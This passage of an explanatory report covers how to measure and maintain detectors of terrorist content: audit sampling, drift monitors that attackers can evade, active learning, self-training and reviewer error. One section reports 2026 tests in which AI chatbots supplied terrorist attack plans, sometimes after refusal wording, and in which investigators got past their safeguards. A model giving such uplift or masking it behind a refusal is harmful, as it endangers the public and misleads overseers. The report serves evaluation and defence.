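The operator can reduce the amount of reviewing needed by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, most obviously in the band of scores just below the threshold. Suppose this band contains 20,000 of the passed items and, at 90% recall, 8 of the 10 daily misses. Reviewers check a random 2,000 items from the band each day.

| | Misses in the band | Misses elsewhere | Misses found per day |
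|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Supporters gradually change their wording | 38 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Supporters adopt a disguise that scores near zero | 8 | 32 | 0.8 |

If the wording changes gradually, the 30 new misses fall in the band of scores just under the threshold. Reviewers find one miss for about every 530 items they read there, nearly 50 times the rate in the purely random audit. Because they read a tenth of the band, the operator can multiply the number of misses they find by ten to estimate that the band holds about 38.

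The disguise lowers recall just as much, but what reviewers find doesn't change. The football video is an example, because nothing in its opening would raise the classifier's score. Sampling near the threshold finds items with borderline scores, so it misses terrorist content that the detector scored far below the threshold, which is what a skilled evader tries to produce.

The operator should therefore also review a small sample from outside the band. With 2,000 such reviews a day, reviewers would find one of the 32 hidden misses about every 15 days. Each find would count for about 490 items, so the estimate of recall would be very unstable, but the operator would also gain an example of the disguise. Larger samples make sense where there is a specific reason for doubt, such as a language with few labels or videos much longer than the part the classifier checks.

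An operator can also compare decision-makers who apply different rules. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) considers settings in which cases go almost at random to people with different decision rules, so a case one person leaves unlabelled might have received a label from another. An operator could create such a setting by sending a random half of uploads to a version of the detector with a lower threshold. If reviewers confirm 210 terrorist items from the strict half and 294 from the lenient half over a week, the strict version must be missing about 84 that the lenient one would catch. Like the side-by-side test before a release, this can't show what both versions miss, and the lenient half produces more false positives.

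De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some gaps by drawing on cases that experts decide consistently. This could backfire in terrorism detection. Reviewers who can't read Kurdish might consistently pass the same Kurdish posts, and the operator would then treat the result of a shared weakness as a reliable label.

An operator can perhaps learn the most for the effort by testing the detector on terrorist material that somebody else collected without using it, such as the alerts from Tech Against Terrorism. If the operator runs 50 such items through the detector and it flags 30, estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. The operator would learn much less from reviewing 50 random items, or even 25,000.

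But the collection may not resemble what the platform receives. Keyword searches find undisguised posts more easily, as in the ISD sample, so they make recall look too high. Searches of the platform miss posts it has already removed, which makes recall look too low. Material from other platforms isn't affected by those removals, but supporters may use different disguises there.

### Monitors that need no labels

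Since labels are so expensive, an operator could monitor the incoming data and call in reviewers only when it changes. A simple monitor compares this week's posts with last month's, so a football tournament could set it off. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that such monitors react to any change, including changes that don't affect accuracy.

Their own earlier method, margin density, is more selective. A classifier's margin is the region where it is unsure which answer is right. For a model without a natural margin, the operator can train many smaller models on different subsets of the features and count an item as inside the margin when they disagree. As *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) explains, the monitor first measures what share of items normally falls in the margin and how much that share varies. It raises an alarm when

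|MD_t − MD_ref| > θ × σ_ref

MD_t is the current share of items in the margin, MD_ref is the normal share, σ_ref is its usual variation, and θ sets the sensitivity. If 2% of items normally fall in the margin, with a variation of 0.1 percentage points, and θ is 3, the alarm goes off when the share drops below 1.7% or rises above 2.3%. People label a batch of items only after the alarm goes off. If accuracy on the batch has dropped, the operator knows the drift is real and can use the labels for retraining.

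Sethi and Kantardzic later argued that an opponent can defeat this method. In their example, legitimate items have the value 1 on two features, X1 and X2, and malicious items have 0 on both. If the detector uses both features, an opponent who tries different combinations will find out that both matter and submit items with 1 on each. These items are identical to legitimate ones, so the detector is confident about them and the margin stays empty.

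If the detector uses only X1, the opponent learns to set X1 to 1 but can't learn anything about X2, because the detector accepts either value of X2. The defender can then train a second model on X2 and keep its outputs secret. The two models disagree on items with X1 at 1 and X2 at 0, so a rise in disagreement alerts the defender.

To test this, Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four datasets, none of them about terrorism: artificial data, mouse movements by people and bots, phishing and ordinary web pages, and handwritten digits. Each dataset formed a stream of 20,000 items, half of them malicious. The simulated attacker began sending probes after 1,000 items and could see only whether the detector accepted them. It then trained its own models on the results, discarded any attack that looked uncertain, and launched the rest after 10,000 items. The table gives accuracy over the whole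 stream.

| Data | Never updated | Margin density | Hidden second model | All labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

Margin density missed all four attacks. Half of each stream came before the attack, so a detector that was perfect at first and then missed every malicious item would score 75%. Scores of 69% to 74% suggest that nearly all of the malicious items got through. The hidden model caught all four attacks and needed labels for only 2.5% of the items. In a longer test with five attacks in a row, margin density caught no attacks on two of the datasets and two attacks on each of the others. The hidden model signalled five on every dataset.

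Margin density failed in the test partly because the simulated attacker deliberately discarded attacks that would have landed in the margin. Supporters who simply blur a flag may be less careful. A hidden model also requires enough informative features to build two good detectors. If both models use only the opening of a video, both will classify the football video as harmless.

The low base rate of terrorist material is a bigger obstacle than any of this. On the invented platform, even if all 30 newly missed items fell in the margin, the margin's share of all items would rise only from 2% to 2.003%, far below the 2.3% that triggers the alarm. Thirty new disagreements between two models would be just as hard to detect. A monitor that works when half the stream is malicious could miss the detector's complete collapse when only one item in 10,000 is malicious, unless the operator applies the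 monitor to a much smaller group of items in which terrorist material is common.

Disagreement between models may be more useful for choosing what to review. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on the artificial data, with 5% of items malicious and labels for 5% of the items collected after an alarm. When they selected items at random, 4% were malicious, compared with 48% when they favoured items the models disagreed on. Malicious items were still 500 times as common in this test as on the platform.

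An opponent can also attack the monitor. Kuppa and Le-Khac describe an intruder who controls some sensors in an industrial plant and changes their readings slowly enough that no alarm goes off and the system records the false readings as normal. Supporters could produce a similar effect without planning it. If the monitor recalculates its normal range every week, and a new slang term shifts the data by one standard deviation a week, the data will move ten standard deviations in ten weeks without ever crossing a limit of three. Kuppa and Le-Khac propose a monitor that compares new items with known classes, and report that it resisted attacks on two sets of cybersecurity data. A simpler safeguard against the slang would be to compare new data with a fixed reference from several months ago.

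### Planted tests

An operator can also supply the true cases itself. Staff take 200 known propaganda videos, apply the disguises that supporters use, and run them through a closed copy of the detector. If it flags 120, its recall on those disguises is 60%. Airports plant test items to check human screeners in much the same way. The test takes little work because staff already know every answer, and they can repeat it with each new version. But it doesn't show how often supporters use each disguise, and it covers only disguises that somebody thought to include. Staff would probably not have planted a video like the football one before a user reported it.

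Published planted tests of terrorism detectors are hard to find. Two organisations published planted tests of AI chatbots in 2026, but these measured what the chatbots answered, not whether the companies detected the users who asked.

Tech Against Terrorism released the first version of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in the summer. According to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*, it covered 27 models, 26 kinds of misuse and 2,339 graded outputs. About a third of the responses gave "meaningful uplift", which CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* defines as what the model provides beyond what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources. The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied content, so a test that checked only for refusal wording would have counted those answers as safe.

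The questions were single, direct requests in English, and testers didn't persist after a refusal or try to get around it. Tech Against Terrorism's director, Adam Hadley, told The Media Line that the results were a lower bound. The results also cover only the misuses the testers chose. CTC Sentinel puts the organisation's full list at 152 items.

In a larger round in October, testers put 627 requests to 134 models. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), 81 models gave a complete answer, 51 gave useful advice, and only two passed provisionally. Users who claimed to be terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for those who claimed to be safety researchers.

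The headline result, that three in five models failed, depends on a strict rule. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. A model that gives such an answer to only one request in 1,000 would still have about a 47% chance of doing so at least once in 627 requests. The rule is defensible because one answer may be all an attacker needs, but the share of models that failed doesn't measure how often requests succeed.

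The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026 and published its report on November 18. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes four tests, one for each chatbot, run without the companies' knowledge. Two concerned a mass-casualty attack and two an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators triggered safeguards on all four, got past them, and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, but agreed with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the chatbots.

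The tests also lacked a baseline. Anthropic questioned whether AI had given the investigators any advantage over ordinary web searches, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), and GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful. OpenAI said it had replayed the requests behind 325 responses with a newer model, which generally refused more often and gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company verified this, and a replay tests a model only on attempts the company already knows about.

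GAO came closest to testing user detection when it recorded what happened to its investigators' accounts. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. Even if the suspension counts as a detection, one success in four tests is compatible with a true detection rate from about 1% to 81%. A proper test would need many more planted accounts, a record of when each one reached a reviewer, and a count of the novelists, students and safety researchers the same detector flagged.

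## Which cases should people label, and how much does retraining help?

In tests on three datasets of Android apps, labelling 50 carefully chosen apps a month improved a malware detector more than labelling 400 picked at random. Retraining helped a great deal where malware was changing quickly, but hardly at all where it wasn't. Comparable tests on terrorist content are hard to find, so applying these results to terrorism detectors takes some judgement.

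Malware suits this kind of research because there are large archives of dated apps and files, so researchers can train a detector on one year and test it on the next. Malware writers also adapt to detectors, and whether a file is malicious usually becomes known eventually. In *CITADEL*, Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025) note that antivirus companies may take weeks to agree on a new variant, but a researcher who returns to the file years later can look up their verdicts. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) count an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flag it on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many such products.

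More than 300,000 new pieces of Android malware appear each month, and an analyst can review about 80 a day. The label budget is the number of cases people can label in a given period. Most budgets in the experiments below are between 50 and 400 apps a month, which is at most five days' work for one analyst.

### Choosing three cases out of ten

In active learning, the model or a rule chooses which unlabelled cases people should label next. The most common rule picks the cases where the model is least certain. If s is the score, from 0 for innocent to 1 for terrorist, a simple measure is

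uncertainty = 1 − |2s − 1|

One rule picks the cases with the highest uncertainty, which is 1 for a score of 0.5 and 0 for a score of 0 or 1. Another rule picks the cases least like past data. The model converts each item into a list of numbers, and the operator measures the distance from that list to the nearest labelled item's list. A new kind of propaganda may be far from every labelled item even if the model gives it a score near 0.

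Suppose the invented platform's detector flags anything that scores 0.5 or more, and reviewers have time to label three of these ten items:

| | Item | Score | Uncertainty | Distance | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy of a known propaganda video | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Terrorist |
| 2 | Supporter's post with an old slogan | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Terrorist |
| 3 | News report with a propaganda excerpt | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.25 | Innocent |
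| 4 | Shopkeeper's post about her town | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.20 | Innocent |
| 5 | Supporter's post with a new slogan | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Terrorist |
| 6 | Angry post about a war | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Innocent |
| 7 | Post in a rarely seen dialect | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.85 | Innocent |
| 8 | Execution video rebuilt in Roblox | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Terrorist |
| 9 | Clip from a new video game | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | Innocent |
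| 10 | Football video with hidden propaganda | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Terrorist |

The detector gets items 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 wrong. Choosing by uncertainty sends reviewers items 3, 4 and 5, all of which are errors. Choosing by distance sends them items 7, 8 and 9. Only item 8, the Roblox video, is an error, but choosing by uncertainty would have missed it. Neither rule selects item 10, the football video, which the detector classifies with high confidence as ordinary football.

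The third approach is rejection, in which the detector gives no verdict on a doubtful case and passes it to a person. If the operator rejects every score from 0.3 to 0.7, reviewers receive items 3 to 6, one more than they have time for. A rejected item has no verdict until a reviewer decides, so the operator has to choose whether it stays visible in the meantime. With active learning, the operator can act on the detector's verdict immediately and use the reviewer's label later for retraining.

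Haque and colleagues combine several measures into one:

priority = (1 − margin) + distance + (1 − confidence)

Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its preferred answer, and margin is the gap between that probability and the next highest. The formula rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1. With only two possible answers, margin is always twice the confidence minus one. For the news report, confidence is 0.62 and margin is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The two measures are therefore identical after rescaling, so the formula in effect counts uncertainty twice and distance once. In this queue it selects items 3, 4 and 5, just as uncertainty alone does. If uncertainty and distance counted equally, the dialect post would replace the news report.

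### How much do well-chosen labels add?

Most of these experiments report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. The invented platform's detector has 90% recall but about 8% precision, so its F1 is about 15%.

Haque and colleagues trained a detector on the first year of each dataset, tuned it on the next six months, and tested it month by month. After each test month, they added 400 labels and retrained. The table gives the average monthly F1 for different ways of choosing the 400. LAMDA is a collection of about a million apps, and the MaMaDroid data describe a sample of those apps in a different way.

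| How they chose the apps | APIGraph, 2013–2018 | LAMDA, 2014–2025 | MaMaDroid, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 67.2% | 30.9% | 26.2% |
| At random | 79.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Smallest margin | 92.3% | 75.7% | 42.7% |
| Greatest distance | 92.1% | 75.3% | 43.1% |
| Combined formula | 93.0% | 77.0% | 44.6% |

Labeling randomly chosen cases barely helped on the MaMaDroid data and helped only slightly more on LAMDA, probably because the detector already had most of those cases right. Either of the simple rules did far better, and combining them added less than two points. A rule based only on low confidence, with a cutoff at 75%, reached just 85.1% on APIGraph. Ranking by confidence should give the same order as ranking by margin, so the lower score was probably due to the cutoff or how it was applied.

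The complete system, which also trains the model to keep the two classes further apart, scored slightly higher than the combined formula. With only 50 labels a month, it reached 90.1% on APIGraph, 70.9% on LAMDA and 30.9% on MaMaDroid, higher each time than with 400 randomly chosen labels. Raising the budget from 50 to 400 added 3.4, 6.8 and 14 points respectively. Choosing cases well made a bigger difference than choosing between good systems. With 400 labels, the system beat its best rival by about 1 point on APIGraph, 13 on LAMDA and 9 on MaMaDroid. On a fourth dataset, of Android apps from 2020 and 2021, it led by about 4 points.

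*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) found much the same with a simpler model and 50 labels a month. On Android apps from July 2020 to December 2021, labeling the most uncertain cases instead of random ones raised F1 from 62.5% to 81.3% and cut the share of malware missed from 48% to 29%. On the APIGraph apps, it raised F1 from 79.2% to 88.7%.

Distance from known examples can be a poor guide to what people should label when true cases are rare. Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, found that picking the apps farthest from known examples selected mostly harmless ones. Training on these biased the detector toward the harmless label and worsened its performance on new data. They got better results by picking the apps closest to known examples, half of them nearest to harmless apps and half nearest to malware. Haque and colleagues did not have this problem, perhaps because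 they measured distance to the single nearest labelled app, while Amalapuram and colleagues averaged it over all the stored examples in each class. On a platform where 9,999 items in 10,000 are innocent, nearly all unfamiliar items would be innocent too.

Amalapuram and colleagues also tested methods on initial training data that were only partly labelled. Their score summarises precision across all levels of recall, averaged over the test months, and the best possible score is 1. On seven months of Windows files, an established method scored 0.795 with every training label and 0.613 with only some, while SEED scored 0.810 with partial labels. On two years of Android apps, the established method scored 0.879 with full labels and 0.780 with partial ones, while SEED scored 0.855 with partial labels. A better training method can therefore make up for many missing labels, although the established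 method with full labels still scored slightly higher on the Android data.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even when the dataset has the same name. One rival system, given 50 labels a month on APIGraph, scored 86.7% in Alam and colleagues' tests and 89.2% in Haque and colleagues'. Alam and colleagues had removed duplicate apps, which may explain the difference. The two papers' best scores on APIGraph, 89.4% for ADAPT and 90.1% for CITADEL, therefore don't show that CITADEL is better.

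### When the detector passes cases to people

McFadden and colleagues tested rejection on 159,839 Android apps from 2021 to 2023, using the first year as training data. In the simpler version of their system, the detector classifies every app, and each month analysts take over the least certain cases. The measure is again F1, averaged over the test months.

| Human work each month | Average F1 |
|---|---|
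| None | 60.8% |
| Analysts take over 400 uncertain verdicts | 74.9% |
| Analysts label 400 uncertain apps for retraining | 77.4% |
| Both | 86.0% |

When people take over the verdicts on the hardest apps, part of the gain is presumably automatic, because those apps no longer count against the detector. Retraining improves the model itself, so the benefit continues into later months. Doing both could take up to 800 reviews a month, or fewer if the same apps are used for both.

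Ordinary classifiers did better than DRMD in some settings. With no human work, the best ordinary classifier scored 3.7 points higher on these apps. On a dataset from 2014 to 2018, with 400 labels a month and no rejection, the best one scored 8.2 points higher. DRMD did better in 60 of the 64 settings that combined rejection with retraining. McFadden and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

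In the fuller version, the detector can call an app harmless, call it malware, or reject it. During training it receives a reward for each correct verdict and a penalty for each wrong one, both about ten times larger for malware because malware makes up about a tenth of the data. Rejecting an app brings a large penalty if the detector's next choice would have been right, and a small reward if it would have been wrong, minus a fixed amount.

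The number of apps the detector rejected was very hard to predict. When the rejected apps also served as the new training data, it ranged from fewer than 3 to 947 a month, depending on the data and the fixed cost. In the setting with fewer than 3, F1 was 53.7%. Removing the fixed cost raised the number to about 16 and F1 to 62.0%. A detector that is confidently wrong rejects few apps, so people have few chances to correct it. McFadden and colleagues therefore tried a fixed budget for retraining labels. When the detector rejected too few apps to use up the budget, they added other uncertain apps, which made the results more stable.

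How much people can help also depends on what the detector records about each case. McFadden and colleagues described the same apps using either 10,000 features or only 379. With 400 labels a month, DRMD reached 77.4% with the larger set and 51.5% with the smaller one. For the same reason, more labels alone wouldn't fix the invented detector's problem with the football video.

### Training on the detector's own answers

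People can label only a tiny share of the data, so some systems also use pseudo-labels, which are the model's own confident answers treated as correct. Suppose most posts with a new slogan still contain older phrases that the detector recognises. The detector gives these posts high scores, the operator adds them to the training data as terrorist content, and the next version learns the new slogan without anyone labelling those posts by hand.

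The same process can make an error permanent, a problem researchers call self-poisoning. In ADAPT, one of the models accepts a "harmless" pseudo-label at a confidence of about 0.97 and a "malware" one at about 0.70. With those thresholds, the queue of ten would yield two terrorist pseudo-labels, for items 1 and 2, and one innocent one, for the football video. The next version would then train on hidden propaganda as an example of innocent football, give similar videos even lower scores, and produce more wrong pseudo-labels with higher confidence.

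Alam and colleagues chose unequal thresholds because malware has a reason to look harmless, while harmless apps have no reason to look like malware. They also adjust each threshold every month:

new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × base threshold

The average confidence is calculated over the apps that the model currently puts in that class, and λ sets its weight in the new threshold. With a base threshold of 0.70, an average confidence of 0.60 and λ at 0.25, the new threshold is 0.675. This lets the system keep learning from changed malware as its confidence falls. But confidence may also fall because the model is getting worse, and the system would then accept weaker evidence when its answers are less reliable.

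The next table shows F1 for a model made of many decision trees. The last column is a reference case in which the model receives the correct label for every app or file after each month.

| Test data | Never updated | Pseudo-labels only | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2020–2021 | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| Android (APIGraph), 2013–2018 | 66.5% | 73.2% | 85.5% |
| Windows (BODMAS), 2020 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
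| Windows (EMBER), 2018 | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% |

Pseudo-labels closed about half of the gap on the first Android dataset and a third on the second. On the Windows data there was little gap to close. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 81.3% that a model reached on the first dataset with 50 chosen labels a month. Comparing them would imply that 50 labels a month are better than a full set of labels, but Alam and colleagues tuned the models separately for the two experiments, and there may be other differences.

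On APIGraph, the share of missed malware fell from 43% to 22%, but the share of harmless apps flagged rose from about 1.0% to 2.3%. The same increase on the invented platform would add about 13,000 false positives a day.

Other self-training methods did much worse. On the EMBER files, a method that updates itself after each new file ended up flagging 92% of the harmless files, while the decision-tree model that nobody updated flagged under 4%. DroidEvolver, an earlier system that had seemed to remove the need for new labels, performed far worse when later researchers tested it with a realistic proportion of malware.

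When people were already labelling the 50 most uncertain apps each month, adding pseudo-labels raised F1 by only 0.4 points on the first Android dataset and 0.7 on APIGraph. Pseudo-labels are most useful as a stopgap when human labels are late or missing. Both Alam and colleagues and Haque and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit pseudo-labels by feeding the system carefully made examples.

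### How often should the operator retrain?

An operator can leave the detector alone, retrain it on a schedule, or retrain it when a monitor signals drift. All four projects update their detectors monthly in their main tests, so their results show that monthly updates can be far better than none, but not which schedule is best.

A rough calculation helps with the schedule. Suppose the detector loses d points of accuracy a month, the operator retrains every T months, and a label takes L months to reach the training data. If retraining fully repairs whatever the labels cover, the average loss is

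d × (T/2 + L)

The hacker-forum classifiers described earlier lost about one point a month. At that rate, with no label delay, the average loss would be 1.5 points if they were retrained every three months and 0.5 if they were retrained monthly. If labels took two months to arrive, the average loss would be 2.5 points with monthly retraining and still about 2.1 with weekly retraining. The operator would gain more by getting labels sooner than by retraining more often. Alam and colleagues point out that such delays are normal for malware, because automated analysis has long queues and human analysts are scarce.

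A steady decline is easier to handle than a sudden change. If supporters adopt a new disguise overnight, an operator who retrains monthly may not respond for weeks, and one who waits for a drift alarm may never respond, because terrorist items are too rare to set it off. When the data are stable, retraining brings little benefit, and each new version may introduce errors. The BODMAS detector in the table would have gained only 0.4 points from complete and correct labels. A reasonable compromise is to retrain on a regular schedule, add updates after a known attack or a confirmed new disguise, and test each update before release, holding back any that doesn't help.

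### Why old examples have to stay

A model can lose old knowledge while it learns from new data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and training on this month's posts changes many of the weights it relied on to recognise last year's. The loss doesn't show up in the new data. If supporters recirculate an old series of videos, the detector may miss material it once caught.

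Alam and colleagues checked for forgetting by testing the final version of each detector on the first year of test data. On the newer Android dataset, both models did worse than the versions in use at the time, and the decision-tree model's extra errors were mainly missed malware. On APIGraph, the final neural network did better on the old apps than earlier versions had. Forgetting doesn't always happen, so the operator has to test for it.

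The usual remedy is replay, in which the operator keeps some old labelled examples and mixes them into each new round of training. Amalapuram and colleagues add a second protection. They record the directions in which the weights moved when the model learned about earlier malware, and remove those directions from each new update. For a single recorded direction v of length 1 and a planned update g, the new update is

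g′ = g − (g · v) v

If v is (1, 0) and g is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4). The model still learns, but in a direction that interferes less with what it learned before.

The operator also has to decide which examples to keep. Suppose a store holds ten examples of an old video series, and each month the operator replaces a random tenth of the store's contents. After two years, only about 8% of the original contents remain, or fewer than one of the ten videos on average. Reserving places for each group, period and language would be safer. After a change in policy, the operator also has to correct the affected labels in the store. Amalapuram and colleagues wait before adding new examples to the store, because malware labels can change in the first weeks and the detector would train on a wrong one repeatedly.

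Discarding the original data is particularly risky if the system relies on pseudo-labels. Alam and colleagues tried this with the decision-tree model on APIGraph. For the first 18 months, it slightly outperformed a model that was never updated, but its average F1 over the whole test period was lower, at 61.2% compared with 66.5%.

### What carries over to terrorism?

The advice to choose cases deliberately and keep old examples probably carries over to terrorism detectors, but the scores and label budgets don't, mainly because terrorist content is much rarer than malware. In most of the Android tests, about one app in ten is malware. With 50 labels a month on APIGraph, CITADEL missed 14.5% of the malware and flagged 0.3% of the harmless apps, for an F1 of about 90%. A detector with the same error rates on the invented platform would catch about 86 of the 100 daily terrorist items but also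 flag 3,000 innocent ones, for an F1 of about 5%.

Rarity also limits what people can learn from labeling. A random sample of 50 apps would include about five pieces of malware, but only about one in 200 random samples of 50 posts from the platform would include a terrorist post. Choosing uncertain items helps only modestly. In the earlier example, the 20,000 items just below the threshold contained 8 missed terrorist items, so labeling 400 of them a month would find one about every six months. Labeling 400 flagged items instead would cover about 33 terrorist items and 367 false positives. A small number of labels can therefore do a lot to reduce false alarms, but it adds very little information about missed detections unless users or specialists supply examples.

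Posts are faster to label than malware, though. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each post could label 400 in less than three and a half hours, while an analyst would need five days for 400 pieces of malware. A large platform could label tens of thousands of posts a month and use some of those labels to look for rare disguises. But difficult posts take longer, and an uncertainty rule selects exactly those.

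These are also the posts on which people are most likely to disagree. Researchers can label malware consistently, if imperfectly, by counting antivirus verdicts, but no similar count can decide whether a sarcastic post supports a banned group. Retraining on contradictory labels can leave the detector as uncertain as before, and the uncertainty rule will then send reviewers more posts of the same kind. An operator could set aside cases where reviewers disagree until someone clarifies the policy, and meanwhile use the budget on clearer cases.

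Waiting for confirmation works with malware because more evidence usually arrives, but with travellers it may never arrive. If officers question someone the system flagged and let him go, finding no evidence that day doesn't prove he was innocent. Training a screening model with every uneventful journey labelled as a confirmed innocent case would mean using something close to pseudo-labels, even though people had supplied the records.

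Finally, propaganda in Bengali shares few words with propaganda in Arabic, whereas an Android app requests the same permissions in every country. A budget of 400 labels split evenly across 20 languages provides only 20 for each, and a rule that ranks all posts together may give some languages fewer. A model that has seen little Kurdish may confidently give Kurdish propaganda low scores, so those posts never reach a reviewer and may even be pseudo-labeled as innocent. The operator can guard against this by reserving part of the budget for each language, assigning reviewers who can read it, and using pseudo-labels in that language only after people have checked a sample of them.

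## How reliable are the reviewers, human or machine?

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed volunteers pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects on a noisy background and asked whether each picture contained a tool. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

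Professional experience doesn't prevent people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Radiologists and American airport screeners show this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards become rare. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* puts the miss rate in breast screening at around 20% to 30% and suggests that rarity may explain about half of those misses. For baggage screeners, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95%. That figure comes from undercover tests in which people tried to get past the whole checkpoint, so rarity can't be the only cause.

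### What changes in the searcher

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They used signal detection theory, which separates two things that an error rate mixes together. Sensitivity, d′, is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. If H is the share of targets that the person reports, and F is the share of harmless items that the person wrongly reports, then

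d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 and a criterion of 0, who catches 89% of terrorist items and wrongly reports 11% of innocent ones. If the criterion rises to 0.75, the same reviewer catches only 69% but wrongly reports just 2%. The reviewer's knowledge hasn't changed, and d′ is still 2.5.

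Caruso and colleagues found that when targets become rare, the criterion for reporting a target shifts by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

Wanting more evidence is reasonable if all errors are equally bad, since nearly all the possible errors are false alarms, but it is a poor policy if missing one attack plan is worse than a hundred unnecessary second looks.

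In most of the experiments, 2% to 5% of cases contained a target. On the invented platform, about 8% of the items in the review queue are terrorist, so targets are no rarer in ordinary queue work than in the laboratory. They are far rarer in a random audit, where about one item in 25,000 is terrorist after supporters adopt a new disguise.

A queue can also contain many targets but few of a particular kind. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in an airport baggage screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The lower figure may partly reflect unfamiliarity, since players had less practice with the rarest items. A content reviewer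 might similarly catch standard propaganda reliably but miss an execution video recreated in Roblox.

It's less clear what happens when people judge posts one at a time, which is more like sorting than searching. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting experiments in which participants got no feedback on their accuracy. When one category became rarer, participants began to include items they would previously have left out. In a task much like checking passports, where people matched unfamiliar faces, they missed more of the rare mismatches only if they got feedback.

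Content reviewers seldom learn immediately whether a verdict was correct, so their standards might shift when a banned group's supporters leave the platform. They might become more reluctant to call a post terrorist, or they might start applying the label to milder posts. The platform's operator can check for either change by giving reviewers the same set of old cases every few months and comparing the verdicts.

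### Fake threats in X-ray images

Airports deal with the problem through threat image projection. Software inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns soon afterwards that it was a test. This measures how many threats each screener catches and also makes threats seem more common than they are.

Some experimental evidence supports the second purpose. *Individual differences* describes a project that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped people find rare targets was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, placed among long stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

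Some misses happen simply because people who answer "nothing here" hundreds of times in a row get into the habit and press the button too soon. In one experiment, people caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last answer, so an undo button may be worth adding to any review tool. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. The equivalent for a video reviewer would be to stop watching early and miss propaganda that starts after 20 seconds of football.

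Operators could test content reviewers with inserted items too. Suppose staff mix 250 known terrorist items into an audit of 25,000 items that the detector passed. The inserted items make up about 1% of the pile and add about two hours of work at 30 seconds an item. If reviewers catch 200 of the 250, their recall is 80%, and the operator can divide the number of real misses they find by 0.8 to estimate how many terrorist items the detector missed in the audited sample.

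The inserted items have to look like ordinary uploads, because an experienced reviewer will recognise a famous video at once. Staff have to remove these items from the audit's counts afterwards.

### Trusting the flag

A reviewer usually knows that the detector flagged a post, and may also see its score or a highlighted phrase. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgment without checking it properly, can lead a reviewer to confirm a false positive or to overlook something because the machine didn't flag it.

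Suppose reviewers of the day's 1,090 flagged items recognise all 90 terrorist ones. If they judge every post for themselves and get 5% of the innocent ones wrong, they wrongly confirm 50 of the 1,000 false positives. If they accept one flag in five without thinking, they wrongly confirm 240, made up of 200 they didn't consider and 5% of the other 800.

The share of flags that reviewers confirm rises from 13% to 30% because the reviewers have become careless. An operator who treats confirmed flags as correct would wrongly conclude that the detector's precision had more than doubled.

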